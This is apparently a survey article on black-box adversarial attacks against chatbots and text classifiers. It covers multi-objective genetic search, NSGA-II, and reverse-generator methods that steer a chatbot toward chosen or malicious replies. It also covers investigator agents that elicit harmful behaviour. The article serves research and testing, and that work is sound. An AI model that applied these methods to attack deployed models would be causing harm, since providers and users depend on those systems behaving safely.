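# Black-box attacks on dialogue systems and generative models by multi-objective search

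## Black-box access, adversarial inputs and competing objectives

A black-box attack on an AI model is a search for inputs that make the model fail, carried out by someone who can send inputs and read the outputs but cannot see the model's internals. The model under attack, or the application around it, is called the victim model. The searcher may be an attacker or a tester trying to find failures before customers do, and the procedure is much the same for both. Dialogue systems (programs that hold a conversation by text or voice) and generative models (which write text or draw pictures) are well suited to this kind of search because their owners usually offer them as online services and keep the internals private.

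Such a search usually has more than one aim. A tester wants inputs that trigger serious failures, but also wants them to resemble what a customer would type, to reveal failures not already on file, and to be found without a million paid queries. Each aim can be expressed as a number that the search tries to raise or lower, called an objective. These objectives conflict. For example, giving the search more freedom to alter a sentence makes it easier to break the model, but the result reads less like language. Multi-objective search is a family of methods for handling such conflicts without assuming that there is a single best answer.

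Deliberately misleading inputs predate modern chatbots. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces them to 2004 work on spam filters and to 2013, when two groups independently found a way to construct them for neural networks. Most of the vocabulary still comes from that period, and it fits classifiers better than it fits chatbots.

### From a wrong label to a bad reply

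A classifier C takes an input x, say a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Suppose the correct label is y. The definition that Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, give for an adversarial example then comes down to two conditions on a changed input x′:

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ y

The double bars stand for the distance between the two inputs, and ε is a small limit on that distance. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any single pixel, with a limit of 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. An attack is targeted if the searcher wants one particular wrong label t, so that C(x′) = t, and non-targeted if any wrong label will do. The average size of the smallest change that flips the label, taken over many inputs, measures a classifier's robustness. A larger average means the classifier is harder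 to fool.

Without the distance limit, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as an attack, because the label changes. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that the limit stands in for visual similarity, so if the pixels have barely changed, the right answer has not changed either. The construction therefore needs one known right answer for each input and an easy way to check that the answer still holds after the change.

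Free text breaks the first of these requirements. Ask a museum's chatbot when it opens on Sunday, and "At ten", "Sundays 10 to 6" and a friendly paragraph with the opening hours in the middle are all correct. There is no y to compare with. A searcher can put one of two things in its place. One is a reference, meaning a text against which to compare the reply: an answer that a person wrote, the model's own answer to the unaltered question, or a sentence that the attacker wants to see. The other is a judge, which is a classifier, a language model or a person who reads the reply and grades it. With M(x′) for the reply and J for the judge's grade, the condition for failure becomes

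J(x′, M(x′)) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that somebody has to choose. An attack success rate, the share of attempts that count as successes, depends on J and τ as much as on the victim model, and judges make mistakes of their own (Rando and colleagues mention implementations that count every reply short of a refusal as a success, harmless ones included).

The second requirement also changes. Rando and colleagues observe that the fault in an image attack depends on the input: "dog" is wrong for one picture and right for another. Harmful text, however, should never appear, whatever the user typed. There is therefore no original answer to preserve and no natural distance limit, and researchers almost always let the attacker send anything. This makes attacks hard to compare, because they can't be ranked by how much they change the input. It also allows trivial cases, such as asking the model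 to repeat a harmful passage that the user has supplied.

Other failures, such as an irrelevant reply or a wrong translation, can only be judged against the input that produced them. For these, keeping the input close to an original still serves its earlier purpose. A search that ignores closeness may find a nonsensical question, and a nonsensical answer to it would not be a failure of the system.

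### What the searcher can see

With white-box access, the searcher knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and can therefore compute gradients. A gradient lists, for each number in the input, how fast the model's error would grow if that number rose a little. One pass through the network gives the whole list. A crude attack then moves every pixel by ε in the direction that increases the error. Xu and colleagues write this as x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where L is the error (the "loss") and ∇ₓL is its gradient.

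An attacker with black-box access cannot compute the gradient directly, but how much they can still learn depends on what the model returns. NIST divides black-box attacks on classifiers into score-based attacks, where the model returns its confidence in each label, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the label. Confidence scores are almost as useful as a gradient to an attacker who can make many queries. The attacker raises one pixel slightly, then lowers it slightly, and uses the difference between the two scores to estimate one entry of the gradient. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 entries, so estimating them one at a time would take about 300,000 queries. Better sampling has reduced that number, and NIST reports that recent black-box attacks on classifiers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. With labels alone, an attacker can start from an input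 that the model already gets wrong and move along the boundary between labels, getting closer to the original image at each step.

Language models have counterparts of both kinds of access. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step they compute a probability for every token in their vocabulary. If the service returns these probabilities, the searcher has score access and can calculate how likely the model was to give a particular reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. Otherwise, the searcher has response-only access and sees just the finished reply. A reply gives less information than a probability but much more than a label, because the searcher can grade the text with a judge or compare it with a reference to get a number that guides the search. That number can change when the same input is repeated, because many chatbots choose their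 words partly at random.

The outputs an attack uses from the victim model are a safer guide to its type than its label, because labels in the literature are unreliable. *Evolutionary Computation for Trustworthy AI* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evolutionary methods, lists both GenAttack and SparseEvo as black-box image attacks, although GenAttack uses class probabilities and SparseEvo uses only the top label. The term "gray-box" is even less reliable. NIST uses it for attacks with partial knowledge of the model, while Xu and colleagues use it for attacks whose generator is trained with full access to the model and then used without that access.

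The searcher can also attack indirectly, by building the input on a different model that is open to inspection and then sending it to the victim. An attack that succeeds this way is said to transfer. This method needs few queries to the victim, but it works only to the extent that the two models share a weakness.

Rando and colleagues note that providers of closed services update their models without announcement and wrap them in filters and other processing. Someone searching for adversarial inputs may therefore be testing a filter while believing it is the model, and an input that worked one month may fail the next for reasons no outsider can establish.

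Access to a model's gradients largely solves the problem of finding adversarial inputs for images, but it helps much less for text. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, and text can't be changed by very small amounts, since no word lies one per cent of the way from "opens" to "closes". Attackers with white-box access have tried following the gradient and then jumping to the nearest real token, but the jump is often so long that the gradient no longer applies. Rando and colleagues describe the result as very inefficient and close to random search, with inputs that tend to be gibberish. The search space is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible inputs of 20 tokens, and each has about a million neighbours that differ by just one token.

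The remaining methods need only a way to produce candidates and a way to score them. They suit the black-box setting but may not find the worst failures. In early 2025, Rando and colleagues and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) both judged that people still found stronger attacks on language models by hand than any automated method did. The second paper adds that automated methods often fell well short of full success even on models without defences. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe.

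### The usual objectives and how to measure them

The first objective is failure severity, which searchers try to measure with a graded score. A yes-or-no measure works poorly because every candidate scores zero until one succeeds, which leaves the search no basis for ranking them. If the attacker has access to the model's scores, the measure can be the probability of the target reply. If the attacker sees only responses, it can be a judge's grade from 1 to 10 or the similarity between the actual reply and the target reply.

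Fluency usually means low perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens w₁ to wₙ it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had probability 1/20, the perplexity would be 20, as though the model had been choosing among 20 equally likely words throughout. Scramble the words of a normal sentence and the figure shoots up. The scoring model need not be the victim: a small open model on the searcher's own computer will do, and then measuring fluency costs no queries. As a sign of good language perplexity is rough. A rare surname raises it. A phrase repeated thirty times lowers it, since by the tenth repetition the next one is no surprise.

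Similarity to the original can be a count of changed words or characters, but such counts ignore meaning, so most methods use embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers, trained so that texts with related meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v,

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

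which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. Here too the measure and the thing it stands for can come apart. "Turn the heating on" and "Turn the heating off" appear in nearly the same contexts, and many embedding models put them close together although a driver would not. The reverse also happens. NIST cites an attack that draws a word as a picture made of typed characters: the meaning for a human reader is identical, and the string of characters has almost nothing in common with the original.

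Diversity differs from the other objectives because it is a property of a set of inputs. A single input can be scored only by how much it differs from the others the search has found, so its score changes whenever the set does. One simple measure is the average embedding distance to the inputs already found. Another is the number of failure categories in which the search has found at least one failure.

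Finally, the number of queries matters. A population of 50 candidates over 40 rounds requires 2,000 calls to the victim model, and another 2,000 to the judge if that is also a paid model. Most searches cap the number of queries and stop when they reach the cap. Comparisons between methods still need to account for queries, because a method with a higher success rate may only have made more of them. Dong and colleagues distinguish two fair designs, one that fixes the query budget and compares results, and one that fixes the target and compares the number of queries needed to reach it.

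### Combining the objectives

The rest of this section uses six invented candidate inputs, each with a success score and a fluency score. Both scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Candidate | Success | Fluency | Candidates that dominate it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | none |
| F | 0.8 | 0.3 | none |
| B | 0.7 | 0.6 | none |
| C | 0.3 | 0.9 | none |
| D | 0.6 | 0.5 | B |
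| E | 0.2 | 0.4 | B, C, D |

One way to choose is to use a hard constraint, optimising one objective and setting a limit on each of the others. For instance, the searcher could look for the highest success among inputs with a fluency of at least 0.5, which selects B. The image attacks above work this way, with ε as the limit. The choice of limit can change the result sharply. A minimum fluency of 0.6 still selects B, but 0.65 selects C, which hardly succeeds.

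A weighted sum combines the objectives into one score, w · success + (1 − w) · fluency, with a weight w between 0 and 1. The first attack on deep image classifiers used this approach. According to Xu and colleagues, Szegedy and colleagues wanted the smallest change that produced a chosen label. They could not solve that problem directly, so they minimised c · ‖x − x′‖² + L(x′, t), trying different values of the constant c. Any ordinary optimiser can handle a single score, but the objectives need comparable scales. Success runs from 0 to 1 and perplexity can run into the thousands, so if they are added without rescaling, the search will in effect ignore success.

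There is a deeper problem, and candidate F shows it. F is a sensible compromise: it gives up a little of A's success for a little more fluency, and no other candidate matches it on both scores. Now look for a weight under which F wins. To score at least as high as A it needs

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) ≥ 0.9w + 0.2(1 − w), which holds only if w ≤ 1/2.

To score at least as high as B it needs

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) ≥ 0.7w + 0.6(1 − w), which holds only if w ≥ 3/4.

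No weight does both. As w rises from 0, C scores highest until w = 3/7, then B until w = 2/3, then A. F never scores highest, and comes closest at w = 2/3, where A and B tie at 0.667 and F scores 0.633. The midpoint between A and B is (0.8, 0.4), directly above F, so F lies below the straight line from A to B. A weighted sum can select only points on the outer hull of the set, and F lies inside it.

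This holds in general. In their lecture notes *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making*, Emmerich and Deutz (2024) prove that optimizing a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an undominated solution, but that varying the weights reaches the whole front only if the front has a suitable convex shape. Where the front curves the other way, the method tends to return solutions at the extremes. Their example is a rectangular enclosure with as much area and as little fence as possible. Every square is undominated, yet with equal weights the weighted sum has no optimum.

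Other single-number formulas can select F despite the dent. One is to maximize success subject to a fluency of at least 0.3. Another is the weighted Chebyshev distance, which scores each candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. If the ideal point is (0.9, 0.9) and success is weighted six times as heavily as fluency, F scores best at 0.6, against 0.7 for A and 1.2 for B. But the attacker has to choose the limit or the ratio in advance, and at the start of an attack on an unfamiliar model nobody knows the right value.

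Pareto selection postpones that decision. One candidate dominates another if it is no worse on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates D because it scores higher on both success (0.7 against 0.6) and fluency (0.6 against 0.5). Neither A nor B dominates the other, because each scores higher on one objective. The candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, F, B and C, form the Pareto front. The search keeps the whole front, and a person later uses it to decide how much fluency a given amount of success is worth.

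An archive stores failures already found, and the search rewards new failures for being different from them. It mainly promotes diversity and can be combined with any of the other arrangements.

### Genetic algorithms and NSGA-II

Genetic algorithms are the most common method for these searches. A genetic algorithm improves a population of candidates over many rounds, called generations, by roughly imitating breeding. In the general scheme given by Dong and colleagues, the algorithm creates a first population, then repeats three steps until the budget runs out: it selects parents by their scores, varies them to produce offspring, and chooses survivors from parents and offspring together.

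For text, the first population might be 50 rewordings of one question to the museum's chatbot. The program sends each to the victim model and scores the reply. It can select each parent by tournament, drawing two candidates at random and taking the better one, which favours good candidates without excluding the rest. Crossover joins parts of two parents, such as the opening of one rewording and the ending of another. Mutation makes a small random change, such as replacing one word with a near-synonym. The program then sends the offspring to the victim model, scores the replies, and removes the weakest candidates from the combined group. This loop doesn't require gradients, and the candidates don't have to be numbers.

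Evolutionary search is not guaranteed to find the best answer. It does better than blind guessing when good candidates tend to have good neighbours, so that a small change to a promising sentence often gives another promising one. Whether this holds depends on how the search represents sentences and which mutations are available. Dong and colleagues rightly complain that studies often change the representation, the scoring and the query budget all at once, which leaves it unclear how much of a success is due to the evolutionary algorithm itself.

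When there is only one objective, it is obvious which of two solutions is better, but with several objectives "better" needs a definition. The most widely used one comes from *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002). The paper presents NSGA-II, the second version of the "nondominated sorting genetic algorithm", which fixes three faults of the first: slow sorting, the loss of good solutions between generations, and a spacing parameter that users had to set by hand. One generation with a population of size N runs as follows.

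1. Pool the N parents and their N offspring, so that a good parent can survive its own children.
2. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front holds every candidate that nothing in the pool dominates. Set those aside, and the second front holds every candidate that nothing in the remainder dominates, and so on.
3. Fill the N places of the next generation front by front, for as long as whole fronts fit.
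4. When a front is too large for the places left, rank its members by crowding distance and take the most isolated ones.
5. Breed the next offspring from the survivors. In the tournaments the lower front number wins, and within the same front the larger crowding distance.

To sort the candidates, the program counts how many others dominate each one. In the example, the counts are 0 for A, F, B and C, 1 for D, and 3 for E. The four candidates with a count of 0 form the first front. Removing them lowers D's count by one (for B) and E's by two (for B and C). D drops to 0 and forms the second front. Removing D brings E to 0, and E forms the third. This sorting takes very little time compared with the calls to the victim model.

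Crowding distance measures how much room a candidate has among its neighbours on the same front. For each objective m, the program lines up the front by that objective, takes the gap between the two neighbours of candidate i, and divides by the full range of the objective on that front. The distance is the sum over the objectives:

d(i) = Σₘ [ fₘ(neighbour above i) − fₘ(neighbour below i) ] / [ fₘ(max) − fₘ(min) ]

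The candidates at either end of a line have a neighbour on one side only and receive an infinite distance, which protects the extremes of the front. (Descriptions vary. Emmerich and Deutz average over the objectives and skip the division by the range, so their version gives different numbers. *A First Runtime Analysis of the NSGA-II on a Multimodal Problem* (2022) states the rule as it appears here, with random choice in case of a tie.)

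On the first front the order by success is C 0.3, B 0.7, F 0.8, A 0.9, with a range of 0.6. The order by fluency is A 0.2, F 0.3, B 0.6, C 0.9, with a range of 0.7. A and C are the ends and get infinity. For the other two:

d(F) = (0.9 − 0.7)/0.6 + (0.6 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.33 + 0.57 ≈ 0.90

d(B) = (0.8 − 0.3)/0.6 + (0.9 − 0.3)/0.7 = 0.83 + 0.86 ≈ 1.69

Suppose the six candidates are three parents and three offspring, so NSGA-II keeps three. The first front has four members, one too many. NSGA-II keeps A and C, gives the last place to B rather than F, and drops D, E and F. With four places, the whole first front would survive, including F. NSGA-II can therefore keep a candidate that no weighted sum would choose, but it is not guaranteed to, and in a small population it drops candidates in the crowded parts of the front first.

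NSGA-II mostly leaves open how offspring are generated. Deb and colleagues suggest choosing parents by tournament, but *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2021) treats the rest as the user's decision. For attacks on language, most of the design work lies in that decision, which covers which words may replace which and what counts as a legitimate sentence.

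When NSGA-II is used to attack a language model, the number of objectives has to stay small. If the scores were independent and random, one candidate would dominate a given other with probability 1/4 for two objectives and 1/32 for five, so with many objectives nearly every candidate lands on the first front and the sorting barely separates them. Randomness in the victim's replies is also a problem because NSGA-II keeps a good candidate until another beats it. A candidate that scored well once through a lucky reply can therefore stay in the population for many generations. Retesting it would expose the lucky score but require more queries.

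Crowding distance spreads candidates over the range of scores without regard to their content, so it doesn't ensure the variety of failures a tester wants. Two prompts that differ by a comma count as far apart if their scores differ, while F, whose scores are close to A's, may have exposed a completely different fault in the chatbot. Dong and colleagues also distinguish trade-offs among objectives from variety of behaviour. A searcher who wants many kinds of failure has to measure the difference between failures directly, either as a separate objective or through an archive.

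## Making a chatbot say a chosen sentence

Early automated attacks on chatbots searched for an input that would make the chatbot produce a chosen sentence. The attacks described here were published between 2018 and 2020, when a typical research chatbot was a sequence-to-sequence model. In such a model, an encoder network turns the user's sentence into vectors, and a decoder network uses them to write a reply word by word. These chatbots learned by imitating recorded conversations and were not trained to follow instructions or refuse requests.

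### Searching for insults with full access

He and Glass (2018) asked in *Detecting egregious responses in neural sequence-to-sequence models* whether a chatbot that had learned from friendly conversation could still insult its user. They trained models on technical-support chats about the Ubuntu operating system, transcribed telephone calls (the Switchboard corpus) and film subtitles, which unlike the other two contain plenty of abuse. They wrote 200 malicious sentences as targets and expanded them to 1,000 with small additions such as "oh" or "well" at the front. They also collected two sets for comparison: 500 ordinary replies that the Ubuntu model had given to test inputs, and 500 strings of random common words.

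For a target y of m words, the search looks for the input x that minimises

L(x; y) = −(1/m) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) + λ · R(x)

The first term is small when the chatbot gives the target a high probability. R(x) is the logarithm of the input's perplexity under a separate language model, so it penalises gibberish. The objective is formally a weighted sum, with λ set to 1 when fluency matters and 0 otherwise, but the penalty acts as a constraint because it no longer applies once the input is as fluent as an average test sentence.

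At each position in the input, one at a time, the algorithm uses the gradient to select the 100 most promising words, tries each in the chatbot, and keeps the best. It makes up to 50 passes over the sentence from each of 10 random starts. Using the gradient makes this a white-box method, but He and Glass use it only to shorten the list of words to try. When they used it to guide the whole search, treating words as continuous quantities, they could produce 63.4% of the ordinary replies, but 0% after converting the optimized inputs back into real words.

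The attack's success rate depends on what counts as "saying" a sentence. Under greedy decoding, the chatbot always picks the most probable next word, so each input has one fixed reply. With this decoding, the search found inputs that produced 65% of the ordinary Ubuntu replies for one version of the model and 82.8% for another. It produced none of the malicious sentences on the Ubuntu or telephone data, and 3% to 6.6% of them on the subtitles. Xu and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with the black-box studies below, write that the method "hardly succeeds" on hand-written malicious replies.

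He and Glass's own headline result is more alarming because it concerns sampling, where the chatbot draws each word at random according to its probability. They count a target as hit if its words are, on average, at least as probable as the model makes the words of real replies. With fluent inputs, they hit about 49% of the malicious targets on Ubuntu, 19% on the telephone data and 60% on the subtitles. If every word has to meet the threshold, the figures fall to about 10%, zero and 9%.

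Even when a target sentence counts as a hit of this kind, the chatbot would rarely produce it. The Ubuntu threshold corresponds to a perplexity of about 52, or a probability of 1 in 52 per word. A four-word insult plus the end-of-sentence marker, exactly at the threshold, would come up about once in 380 million samples. Any particular sensible reply may be just as rare, and He and Glass's point is that the model gives the insult a probability comparable to that of proper answers. They did not estimate how often the chatbot would produce an insult of any kind.

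They attribute this to training the model only on examples of what to say, with none of what not to say. Ubuntu users talk constantly about killing processes, so a threat to kill somebody is statistically plausible. He and Glass (2019) addressed this gap in a follow-up, *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*. They searched for inputs that triggered malicious targets, trained the model to make those replies less likely, mixed in ordinary training, and searched again. On Ubuntu, the hit rate for malicious sentences kept out of this training fell from 12.6% to 2%, and to zero when they added paraphrases of the training targets. However, perplexity rose from 59.5 to 62.1.

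### Fixed edits without a search

Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, chose their input edits in advance, without needing the model's internals or outputs. A model is over-sensitive if its reply changes after edits that should not affect it, such as swapping neighbouring words or paraphrasing. It is over-stable if its reply stays the same after edits that reverse the meaning, such as inserting "not".

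Niu and Bansal's Ubuntu chatbots were too sensitive to paraphrasing and not sensitive enough to negation. The score, out of 100, measured the overlap between the technical verbs in the chatbot's reply and those in the human reply. One model scored only 5.94 on the original input, so its replies rarely matched the human ones even before the input was changed. Machine paraphrasing of the input lowered the score to 4.25. When the first verb of every utterance was negated, the score was 6.06, a difference from the original within the noise. In another test, two bots had to find the one entry that their private databases shared. They normally succeeded 94% of the time, and still did so 82% of the time when Niu and Bansal replaced everything the bots wrote to each other with random words.

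Training on the edited inputs improved results on both edited and normal inputs. After training on all the harmless edits together, the Ubuntu model scored 6.74 on normal inputs.

Over-stability, where many different inputs lead to the same reply, is an obstacle for someone who wants one particular sentence. In their follow-up, He and Glass found that a single stock reply, such as "I don't know", made up around 30% of their baseline models' output.

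### A generator that works backwards from the reply

In *Say What I Want*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019) dropped both the need for access to the model's internals and the requirement that the reply match the target sentence exactly. They attacked a public chatbot from ParlAI, a research platform, and could see only its replies. The chatbot had been trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges. An input succeeded if the reply was close enough in meaning to the target, measured by averaging the word vectors in each sentence and taking the cosine between the two averages.

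The attacking program is itself a sequence-to-sequence model, called a reverse dialogue generator. It takes the desired reply and generates an input that might produce it. To give the generator a starting point, the researchers sent 160,000 tweets to the target chatbot, recorded its replies, and trained the generator to predict each tweet from the reply.

They then improved it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and adjusts itself according to a numerical reward. Write π(I | O\*) for the probability that the generator proposes input I for the target O\*, and R(I) for the similarity between the victim's reply and O\*. The aim is to raise the average reward J = Σ π(I | O\*) · R(I), summed over all possible inputs. Because ∇π = π · ∇log π, its gradient is

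∇J = Σ π(I | O\*) · R(I) · ∇log π(I | O\*)

which is an average over inputs drawn from the generator. A sample of N inputs therefore gives an estimate, and the update to the generator's weights θ, with step size α, is

θ ← θ + α · (1/N) Σ R(Iᵢ) · ∇log π(Iᵢ | O\*)

This is the REINFORCE algorithm. It uses the gradient of the generator, which the attacker owns, and needs only the number R from the victim, so it suits black-box access. The formula in *Say What I Want* has an extra factor π inside the average, which looks like a mistake because drawing the samples from the generator already accounts for it. Liu and colleagues set rewards below 0.5 to zero. If three inputs earn 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, the update gives the first 1.5 times as much weight as the second and ignores the third.

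In the test, the generator lists its 50 or 200 most probable inputs for a target, and the attacker sends them all and keeps the best. In one success, the input "you weren't invited" made the chatbot answer "i was there". Training the generator requires many more queries. Pre-training took 160,000, and one pass of reinforcement learning over the same targets takes at least as many again. The attacker can then use the generator for any number of new targets, so training it is worthwhile only for an attacker with many sentences in mind.

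The targets came in two kinds, with 200 in each of three length groups. "Generated" targets were replies the victim chatbot had given to other tweets, so an input that produced them certainly existed. "Real" targets were sentences people had posted. At a similarity threshold of 0.5, the success rate was roughly 80% to 100% for both kinds. At 0.7, the generator still succeeded for about 80% of the generated targets of four words or more, but did much worse on the real ones.

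### A fresh search for every target

A year later, much of the same group attacked a Twitter chatbot of the same design in *Chat as Expected* (Liu, Derr and colleagues, 2020). Their program starts as a plain language model trained on 1.9 million tweets and adapts to one target at a time. After each word it writes, the program completes the sentence in five different ways, sends every version to the chatbot, and averages the rewards to judge that word. It then trains on the best completions as ordinary examples. The search stops at the first success or after 50 rounds.

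Getting this feedback takes up to 250 queries per round, with five sentences of up to ten words each and five completions per word. A failed search takes up to 12,500 queries.

The average similarities for real targets allow a comparison. Both studies report exactly the same baseline figures, so they presumably used the same sentences.

| Input sent to the chatbot | Targets of 1–3 words | 4–6 words | 7–10 words |
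| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The tweet that the target originally answered | 0.439 | 0.518 | 0.566 |
| Reverse generator before reinforcement learning, one try | 0.446 | 0.529 | 0.559 |
| After reinforcement learning, one try | 0.486 | 0.560 | 0.588 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 50 | 0.599 | 0.678 | 0.709 |
| After reinforcement learning, best of 200 | 0.621 | 0.694 | 0.726 |
| Fresh search for each target | 0.690 | 0.726 | 0.748 |

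Reinforcement learning added between 0.03 and 0.04, while having 50 tries instead of one added about 0.12. The best of 50 arbitrary tweets would also beat a single tweet, but neither study includes that control, so these results don't show how much the learned generator helped.

*Chat as Expected* raises a similar doubt. Before the experiments, Liu and colleagues sent 200,000 tweets to the victim and stored the replies. Each search begins with the five tweets whose replies were closest to the target. Because the chatbot repeats itself so much, the closest stored reply to a generated target may already be close enough to count as a success. The reported success rates (85% to 100% at a threshold of 0.5, and about 80% even at 0.8 for generated targets of four words or more) don't distinguish targets matched by a stored reply from those the method had to learn to reach.

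The study's other task was to make the reply contain a given word w. Here the reward was

R(S) = maxₜ [ pₜ(w) − the highest pₜ of any other word ]

where pₜ is the victim's probability for each word at position t of the reply. The reward turns positive when w becomes the most likely word somewhere in the reply. This attack therefore needs score access, although the title calls the victim a black box without qualification.

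### Success falls as the target becomes stranger

| Target | Search | Rule for success | Success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replies the Ubuntu chatbot already gives | He and Glass | exact greedy reply | 65–83% |
| Malicious sentences, friendly training data | He and Glass | exact greedy reply | 0% |
| Malicious sentences, film subtitles | He and Glass | exact greedy reply | 3–7% |
| Random strings of common words | He and Glass | any of their rules | 0% |
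| 200 common words | *Chat as Expected* | reply contains the word | 65% |
| 50 malicious words | *Chat as Expected* | reply contains the word | 30% |

The 30% success rate for malicious words also came from a larger search, with twice as many sentences per round and twice as many rounds. A reply can contain a rude word without insulting anyone, as in one success where the chatbot swears about something it says it does not want to eat.

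Both black-box studies used ordinary tweets and the victim chatbot's own replies as target sentences, and neither tried to produce a whole malicious sentence. Yet both open with the danger of chatbots being led into malicious or sensitive speech, and both mention Tay, the Microsoft chatbot that users goaded into racist posts. The only evidence on whole malicious sentences comes from He and Glass, and it is mostly negative for exact replies.

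### Fluency by construction

He and Glass included fluency in their search and checked it against a threshold. The two black-box studies do not include fluency in their searches. They argue that a program trained on tweets produces text that resembles tweets, and both state that their inputs are "smooth and natural utterances", but neither reports perplexity or human ratings to support this.

The argument is sound at the start of the search but weakens as the search goes on. The reward depends only on the victim's reply, so if gibberish produces a better reply, the update moves the generator towards gibberish. *Say What I Want* limits this drift by listing the generator's most probable inputs, but the updates have already changed which inputs are probable. The published examples are mixed. "how is nephew?" and "honestly i miss my brother" could pass for tweets, but "neither ready pls" and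 "so i have a friend in the sea" are less convincing, and the researchers chose which examples to show.

### How close is close enough?

The evidence that chatbots can be manipulated rests mostly on the similarity score, and there are good reasons to distrust it. Three years earlier, *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016; a different Liu) had compared the same averaged-vector measure with people's ratings of chatbot replies. It found a rank correlation of 0.23 on Twitter and none on Ubuntu, where two groups of human raters' ratings correlated at 0.95. Those ratings concerned whether a reply was appropriate, which is not quite the same as whether two sentences mean the same thing.

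The level of the scores in that study is a more serious problem. Replies from five ordinary systems, which nobody was steering, scored between 0.48 and 0.60 on average when compared with a person's actual reply on Twitter. The top row of the similarity table above has the same range. A chatbot therefore reaches about 0.5 just by taking part in the conversation, so a success rate near 100% at that threshold is very little evidence that an attack can steer it.

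High similarity scores can also mislead. When Niu and Bansal negated the verbs in their inputs, the similarity between the original and edited text stayed at 0.96 or 0.97. *Say What I Want* lists a success with a score of 0.952 in which the target was "i'm just trying to be a good person" and the reply began with "i'm not". Averaging also inflates the scores of long sentences, because an average over more words tends to be closer to the average of the language as a whole. This probably explains why longer targets looked easier in *Chat as Expected*, even though each added word would make an exact match harder.

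For ordinary sentences, some of the effect does not depend on the relaxed target. A few of the published examples match the target word for word, and the gain over the original tweets (from 0.566 to 0.748 for the longest targets) is too large for the measure alone to explain. The studies show that someone with a few hundred or a few thousand queries can steer this kind of chatbot towards a bland remark of their choosing, but not that they could make it say anything they liked. Later searches avoided the problem by dropping the chosen sentence, for instance by looking for replies that were merely long or irrelevant.

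### What carries over to instruction-tuned models

The success rates do not carry over to today's instruction-tuned models. These models have learned to do what the user asks, so one can usually get a harmless sentence without any search by asking the model to repeat it. The chatbots of 2018 failed to produce insults because their training data made insults improbable, whereas developers now train models to refuse harmful requests. This training is a large-scale version of the "what not to say" that He and Glass found missing. The similarity score would also be a poor guide today, because a refusal to explain something can share most of its vocabulary with the explanation.

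The idea of a reverse generator has lasted better. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) train language models to write prompts that elicit a described unwanted behaviour. As in *Say What I Want*, most of the computation happens during training, and the trained model can handle new targets. Training begins with supervised examples and continues with DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse outputs, instead of REINFORCE. A further stage encourages the model to try new strategies, an objective missing from the 2019 and 2020 studies. Li and colleagues report success on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, and an 85% success rate at inducing false statements, using prompts that people can understand.

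## Genetic attacks that change words but keep the sentence fluent

The chatbot attacks used a doubtful similarity score to decide whether they had succeeded. Attacks on text classifiers mostly avoid this problem. A sentiment classifier labels a film review "positive" or "negative", and an attack succeeds if replacing a few words flips the label while the review still says the same thing. Preserving the meaning is now the difficult part. In *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) found on four film reviews that as a greedy search lowered the classifier's confidence in the right label, the number of replaced words rose rapidly and the similarity to the original fell.

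### One objective and several limits

Later work often uses the genetic attack by Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, as its point of comparison. The attack needs score access and has a single objective, the probability of the wrong label. Its central step replaces one word:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms.
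2. Find its eight nearest neighbours among word vectors adjusted so that synonyms lie close together, and discard any beyond a fixed distance.
3. Keep the four that a language model considers most likely in that context.
4. Try each one in the victim model and keep the one that most raises the probability of the wrong label.

The attack keeps 60 altered versions of the text and runs for up to 20 generations. Crossover creates a child by picking each word at random from one of two parents, and the replacement step then changes one more word. The search stops as soon as a version flips the label. Fluency and closeness to the original serve only as constraints. The attack uses the language model to filter out unlikely words and may change at most 20% of a review.

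On 1,000 IMDB film reviews, the attack fooled an LSTM (a network that reads text one word at a time) in 97% of cases and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Applying the replacement step greedily, without a population, succeeded in 52% of cases and changed 19% of the words. In one example, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" and "kids" with "youngsters", among other swaps, and the classifier went from 78% confidence in "negative" to 60% confidence in "positive". The attack succeeded less often, in 70% of cases, when the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences it altered for that task averaged only nine words.

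Alzantot and colleagues note that a higher limit on changed words would raise the success rate and lower the quality. But their search treats all candidates below the limit as equally acceptable, so it cannot show how much quality falls for a given gain in success rate.

### Making closeness an objective

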